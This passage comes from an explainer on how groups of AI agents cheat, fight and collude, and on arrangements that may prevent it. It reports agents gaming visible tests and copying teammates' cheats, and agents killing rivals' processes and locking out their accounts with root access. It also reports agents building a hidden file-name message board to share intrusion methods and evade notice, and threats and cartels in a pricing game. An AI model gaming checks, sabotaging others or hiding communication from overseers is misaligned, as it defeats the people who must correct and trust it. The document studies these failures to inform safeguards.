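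When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, which listed each teammate's code from the previous round and marked it as accepted if it had passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Most of the increase came from one sentence in the teams' instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents that received this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, and team agents that did not receive it cheated in 4 of 68.

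Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of the example, because some problems are more tempting to cheat on than others, and on those problems both the first cheat and the later ones are more likely. Vaid avoided this difficulty in other experiments by planting cheats in the record, and the effect was still very large. Planting a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

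### Permission or method

Agents may copy a teammate's accepted cheat because they infer that cheating is allowed, or because it shows them how to cheat. To compare these explanations, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Nearly every agent copied it when the record marked it as accepted, and most still copied it when the record marked it as rejected. When the record included a line about an audit reversing the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Agents evidently copy partly because they think cheating is allowed, and partly because they have working code to imitate after every honest attempt has failed.

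This limits what a reviewer can achieve. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat there went on to cheat. Vaid proposes testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

Agents often wrote in their reasoning that they were copying the cheat because the team had accepted it. Anderson reports that outside the laboratory, in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, agents similarly cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue. It is unclear how much their peers influenced them, since they may already have been inclined to misbehave.

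Honest agents could sometimes limit the spread. When the cheat had no label, a message in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. But when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite such a warning. As in the hidden-profile tasks, one agent had the decisive fact, but the group had already settled on something else. Vaid therefore suggests warning the team before the system accepts any work, and accepting code only after it passes tests the agents can't see.

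The tendency to cheat carried over to new problems, at least for a while. When the same conversation continued to a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the previous problem cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect evidently came from the agent's context, so starting a new agent removes much of it.

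### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

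On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. A single cheat can therefore spread widely through a network, but the results on the two problems differ too much to predict how often it will. Discouragement may also have caused some of the cheating. In a related experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing only the failed work of six honest teammates, and none did when the record was empty.

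### Which agents copy, and what they copy

Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the models in Vaid's study. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test and did not cheat. Other Claude models have copied bad examples. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models until they cheated, then gave the small models' code to stronger models as a reference. Claude Opus 4.7 copied one kind of cheat in up to 85% of its submissions and Opus 5 in up to 17%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%.

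That cheat was a settings file that made failed tests appear to have passed. Hu and colleagues note that such a file resembles ordinary test setup that a programmer might reuse. A cruder trick, which ended the test run before it could record a failure, appeared in at most 19% of Opus 4.7's submissions. Models seem to copy a cheat more readily if it looks legitimate. The cheats in Vaid's study broke a rule in every agent's instructions, so Opus 5.5 might do less well against better-disguised cheats. Hu and colleagues also found that having agents review the code reduced cheating, but separate reviewers sometimes rejected honest solutions.

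Beliefs seem to spread less easily than cheats. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a coding team of six a belief and instructions to spread it. A love of whales generally spread better than harmful ideas such as AI dominance over people, which Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not adopt at all. A brief warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all the spread, and Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the risk real but limited for now. Cheats probably spread more easily because they help an agent finish the work it already has, whereas promoting a love of whales takes it away from that work.

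## Arrangements that may prevent conflict: the 1,000-agent Fermat team

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in a 129-page paper in 1995. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that a team of 1,000 Claude agents, about four times as many as in each of Vaid's networks, had taken 28.7 hours to write a proof that a computer could check step by step. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how the researchers arranged the work. Several of the arrangements removed things that agents had fought over elsewhere.

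### How the team worked

The agents ran an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 and wrote in Lean, a programming language for proofs of this kind. The researchers gave them 60 statements to prove, made up of the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. They also supplied a one-sentence sketch of the route, the definitions the statements use, and 47 smaller results from an earlier run.

One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. The researchers told the lead to split the problem into parts and assign them, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead and check with it if a task was unclear. They gave no other guidance on organising the team. During the run, software reminded the lead 19 times how much time was left and encouraged it to keep going.

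The lead can't have supervised the helpers closely. If it had divided its time equally, each would have had about 103 seconds of its attention over the whole run. The agents probably coordinated more through a shared database, which they used to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. If two helpers try to claim the same task, the database can check that the task is free and record the claim in a single step, called a transaction, so that only one claim succeeds. The other helper loses a moment, rather than the hours it might have lost if it had discovered the overlap only after finishing the proof.

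Each agent had its own virtual machine and its own branch of the code. To add a proof to the main version, an agent opened a merge request (also called a pull request), and a grader checked the result. The researchers monitored the agents' actions during the run and afterwards.

The Fermat agents needed separate machines for practical reasons. A single shared machine reached its limits at about 100 agents, and the researchers had to stop or restart more than half of their 100-agent runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Martin also reports that early attempts at the previous Fermat proof failed because agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. He does not attribute either problem to sabotage. But a machine without enough memory for all its agents is much like the shared directory in which the Mythos 5 mathematics agents killed one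 another. The Fermat agents each had their own machine, so there were no other agents' processes on it to kill.

### Why the agents had little to fight over

In the turf war, a working Go backend was useless to the user who wanted Rust. The choice of method matters less in Lean, because a proof that uses an earlier theorem depends on what the theorem states and rarely on how someone proved it. If two helpers prove the same milestone in different ways, either proof will do, although one helper has wasted some effort.

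The grader was also in place before the work began, so the Fermat agents did not have to choose a test. The Mythos 5 agents that held a performance contest had to negotiate the test themselves, which let the Rust agent look for measures that favoured Rust.

Definitions are a more likely source of trouble. Two mathematicians can define the same object in different but sound ways, and a theorem about one version may not apply directly to the other. The researchers settled the most important of these choices in advance by supplying the definitions for all 60 statements.

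The earlier run, in September, took this approach further. Dozens of agents and one researcher used Prove2Me, a platform that researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) built with two colleagues. It links each statement to the smaller statements its proof will rely on. Any agent could split a statement, and the others could look up which unproved pieces were ready to work on. According to Anthropic, the platform kept statements and proofs in different files, and described each statement in ordinary language so that agents could find and reuse it. An agent could therefore plan to use a theorem that a teammate had not yet proved, because the statement fixed exactly what the proof would provide. The coding pairs that Khatua and colleagues tested lacked this kind of agreement about what each part would provide, and their halves of a program often merged cleanly but did not work together.

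The September run took 11 days and about six billion output tokens. The November team had neither Prove2Me nor a researcher directing it, yet it used a third as many tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. But it also used a newer model and started with the 47 results from the September work, so the comparison doesn't show that 1,000 agents with a lead work better than a few dozen with a researcher.

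It is also unclear how much the lead contributed. In the fantasy-game experiment, appointing a "CEO" made little difference. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) suggests that the task may matter more. It compared 180 arrangements of agents with matched budgets and found that extra agents help on tasks that divide well, but can make results much worse on tasks where each step depends on the last. A proof with 60 separate milestones divides well. A second run with 1,000 equal agents would show whether they needed a lead.

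Large numbers of agents can migrate a program together if they all have the same target. According to the newsletter of the software company TinyFish, hundreds of Claude agents translated about 750,000 lines of code into Rust for Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. Two reviewing agents checked each file, and the agents kept fixing faults until the existing tests passed. This was the same kind of job as in the turf war, but every agent had instructions to write Rust.

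The Fermat run is therefore good evidence about accidental clashes but provides little evidence about agents with incompatible instructions, because all 1,000 agents shared one goal and had a lead to settle doubts. A closer match to the turf war would have two leads, each told to build the proof on a different definition, and a main version that could hold only one of those definitions.

### Which remedy for which failure

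The table matches the main remedies with the failures they address. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which the agents had compatible tasks.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Separate machines and limited permissions | Killed processes and lockouts | Separate machines worked in the Fermat run; Anthropic has reported no turf war with limited permissions |
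| Visible claims on tasks | Duplicated or overwritten work | Repeated work fell from 78% to zero in *Before the Pull Request* |
| Notice of other agents and their tasks | Mistaking a rival for a saboteur | Pairs did much better with each other's full tasks and orders to cooperate; the test did not measure sabotage |
| A route to a human | Contradictory instructions | No direct test with rival agents |
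| A shared forum and common rules | Flooded queues and lost information | Mixed: messages reduced merge conflicts between coding agents, but a private channel led to price-fixing |

Limiting permissions would have the most predictable effect. The worst tactics in the turf war depended on root access, which supports the security executive Kevin Surace's complaint about excessive privilege. If each agent could propose a new backend but only a separate program could deploy an approved one, no agent could lock a rival's account or kill its backend. The three instructions would still contradict each other, but the agents would run into the contradiction while waiting for approval, before any of them had damaged a live server.

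A visible claim would show the Go agent that the Rust agent was already replacing the backend. This could prevent a misunderstanding, but the claim would be a poor way to choose a language, since the Rust agent might have started only a minute earlier. An agent can also ignore a claim unless permissions enforce it.

Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) recommends several of these measures to companies. Each agent should have its own credentials, a written role and a place on a roster of every person's and agent's responsibilities. A few clear security boundaries should determine what information agents can see. Separate credentials help an administrator trace a harmful change to the agent that made it. In the turf war, however, the agents already had separate accounts, and root access would have let any of them use another's.

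The same guidance warns that agents have no access to anything a team hasn't written down. A notice about other agents therefore has to be somewhere the agent will read it, preferably in its instructions. One engineering leader at Anthropic used agents to check whether anyone was already working on each task in a backlog. Other agents then took tasks from the resulting list. The advice is sensible, but it comes from the company's own experience, with no comparison group, and the guidance promotes an Anthropic product for putting agents into team chats.

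Some remedies can also make agents too timid. Anthropic's guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* advises developers to tell an agent whose code it is when the agent reports nearby problems without fixing them. It also covers agents that ask for unnecessary approvals. For a model that stops too early, it suggests an instruction that begins, "Please avoid stopping while you still owe work the user asked for." That instruction is useful for one agent on a long task, but it could prolong a fight on a shared server, so a developer would need to add that another agent's conflicting orders are a good reason to stop.

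### A person who answers

Human attention can become scarce when agents do much of the work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive agents there worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. If 1,000 agents each asked one question a day and each answer took three minutes, the answers would take 50 hours a day.

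People therefore have to choose which questions reach them. In the backlog project, people first reviewed every agent decision and marked the ones that needed human input. They then taught the agents to raise such decisions themselves. Anthropic also recommends that agents group their questions, repeat the necessary background and limit how much each person sees at once. Some of its teams have an agent whose only job is to decide what to pass on to people. Agents get more freedom on a type of task once they have done it well repeatedly.

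Such a filter might miss a turf war at the start, because no agent knows that its instructions conflict with another's. But an agent that suspects sabotage on a company's server has an even better reason to tell someone. If the rule were to report the problem whenever someone has undone the same work twice, the agent would not have to work out whether a saboteur, a colleague or another agent was responsible, or why they did it.

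The question also has to reach someone who can answer it. Anthropic's guidance is for teams whose members share a goal, where the right person is usually easy to find. The three users in the turf war might not have known of one another, and each had authority over only one instruction, so the person to ask would be whoever was responsible for the server.

While one agent waits for an answer, its rivals can take over. This makes asking a bad choice for an agent that expects the others to fight, as in the simple game of asking and fighting. It would help to have a freeze, in which the server kept the existing program running and refused new versions once any agent had reported a conflict, until a person decided. An agent that asked would then lose time but not its place. An agent could misuse the freeze to hold up its rivals, so the person in charge would need to see who had called for it and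 why.

### Forums that help and forums that harm

For overloaded systems like the job queue, Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on best practices. It adds that the result would depend on the agents' instructions and motives, and on how readily the underlying model collaborates. Agents could agree to send requests slowly, but any of them could still gain by breaking the agreement, so they would need a public record of requests or a limit that the system enforces.

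The same tools can support a cartel, as the private channel did in the pricing game. An agreement to slow down in a queue helps everyone who is waiting, but an agreement to keep prices high harms buyers, who have no part in making it. The designer of a forum therefore has to consider people outside it whom its agreements could affect.

Withholding a forum may not keep agents apart either. Anderson describes how the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face made their own, using file names inside a compromised package manager (a program for installing other software) as a hidden message board. Agents used the board to share ways of breaking into systems, and some may have succeeded only because of this help. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually rebuilt it.

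This is a reason to provide an official channel that people can read, though agents may still set up a hidden one. Someone also needs to monitor the group's activity as a whole. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues in which monitoring agents one at a time failed when harmful work was spread across several of them. A hacking group had already used this method with Claude in a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, giving harmless-looking tasks to separate subagents.

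### Deference and competition in training

How agents treat each other depends on their training as well as on the limits set by permissions and forums. Anderson argues that developers face a tradeoff when they train an agent to work under another. The agent learns to defer, which makes it useful in a team like the Fermat one. But if it defers too readily, it may abandon its own task for whatever the group is doing, and large-scale collusion becomes easier. OpenAI believes that training agents as subagents was an important reason they deferred to others in the Hugging Face attack.

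Training agents to compete carries different dangers. The agents may learn to exploit others, seek power over them, or hold on to their current goals so firmly that people find them harder to correct. Anderson's example is the training that contributed to Claude's misconduct in Vending-Bench Arena. That misconduct included threats and cartels, so competitive training seems able to produce collusion as well as conflict, and the two dangers overlap more than the argument suggests.

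Developers may also reward each agent according to how much it contributed to a group's result, because equal shares encourage free-riding. If ten agents split a reward equally, an agent whose work adds 10 points to the total receives only one of them. But rewarding individual contributions encourages agents to exaggerate their work, or to hide it so that others can't take the credit. A record of claims and finished tasks, like the Fermat database, would be less reliable if the agents writing in it had learned to do either.

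Anderson thinks adding an AI grader to penalise such behaviour would not be enough, because as long as the behaviour brings a high reward, training also favours agents that do it in ways the grader can't detect. The warning is sound, but developers can also remove the training that encourages the behaviour. Doing so helped with Opus 4.8, though it made the model somewhat worse at business.

### Testing groups

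Developers could judge these trade-offs better if they tested groups more often. Anderson complains that current evaluations largely fail to measure what groups of agents can do or tend to do. The argument is that safety often does not carry over from individuals to groups, and Agrawal and colleagues' proof about corrigibility is one example. A test of a single agent might reveal that it is willing to cheat, but not whether the cheating would spread through a hundred copies.

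Anderson is especially worried about copies of a model going wrong together, which can happen without a secret plan or a lasting harmful goal. If some feature of a shared codebase causes one instance to misbehave, it may do the same to every other instance that works there. Safety arguments that rely on the absence of a consistent hidden goal would miss this danger. A monitor that is a copy of the same model might also fail in the same way, which is a reason to use a different model, ideally from a different family.

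Anderson also predicts, more speculatively, that groups of agents may tend to be more ambitious than their members were, because agents with ambitious goals need more help and so have more reason to recruit others. The OpenAI agents offer only mixed support for this. They sought out others when they got stuck, but they kept to the modest goal of obtaining the answers to their cybersecurity tests. A group evaluation would have to run long enough to show whether goals change.

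### New training environments and institutions

Anthropic's August study ends by calling for developers to build training environments that put agents under social pressures like those that shaped human cooperation, and for people to redesign social systems for participants that can copy and improve themselves. Anthropic argues that agents won't coordinate just because they are more intelligent or because each one behaves well individually. Its models understand in the abstract that sources have interests and that a consensus can be wrong, but they aren't disposed to act on this without prompting.

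Anderson's warnings apply to the proposed environments too, because the outcome depends on what they reward. An environment that rewards an agent only for finishing its own migration teaches it to fight. If any truce earns a reward, agents may learn to abandon their users' instructions, as the losers of the Mythos 5 contest did. It might be better to reward an agent for stopping the damage, keeping the old program running and telling its user honestly what happened. Researchers could train agents to do this in software conflicts, then test them in unfamiliar settings, such as a budget dispute.

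Redesigning institutions may be harder. Many human rules assume that a participant is one person who can't be in two places. If a forum gives every agent a vote, someone who starts 1,000 copies has 1,000 votes. Anthropic also points out that agents have less reason than people to talk before acting. People often hold long meetings first, partly because doing the wrong work wastes a lot of effort. For an agent, explaining a situation takes about as much effort as acting on it. Acting first can be efficient on a private branch, where a mistake is easy to discard, but it is dangerous on a live server.

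In the Fermat run, Anthropic's researchers did much of what an institution would do. They chose the goal, appointed the lead, and provided the machines and the grader. When agents belonging to different people meet on a shared system, someone needs the authority to make those decisions for all of them.
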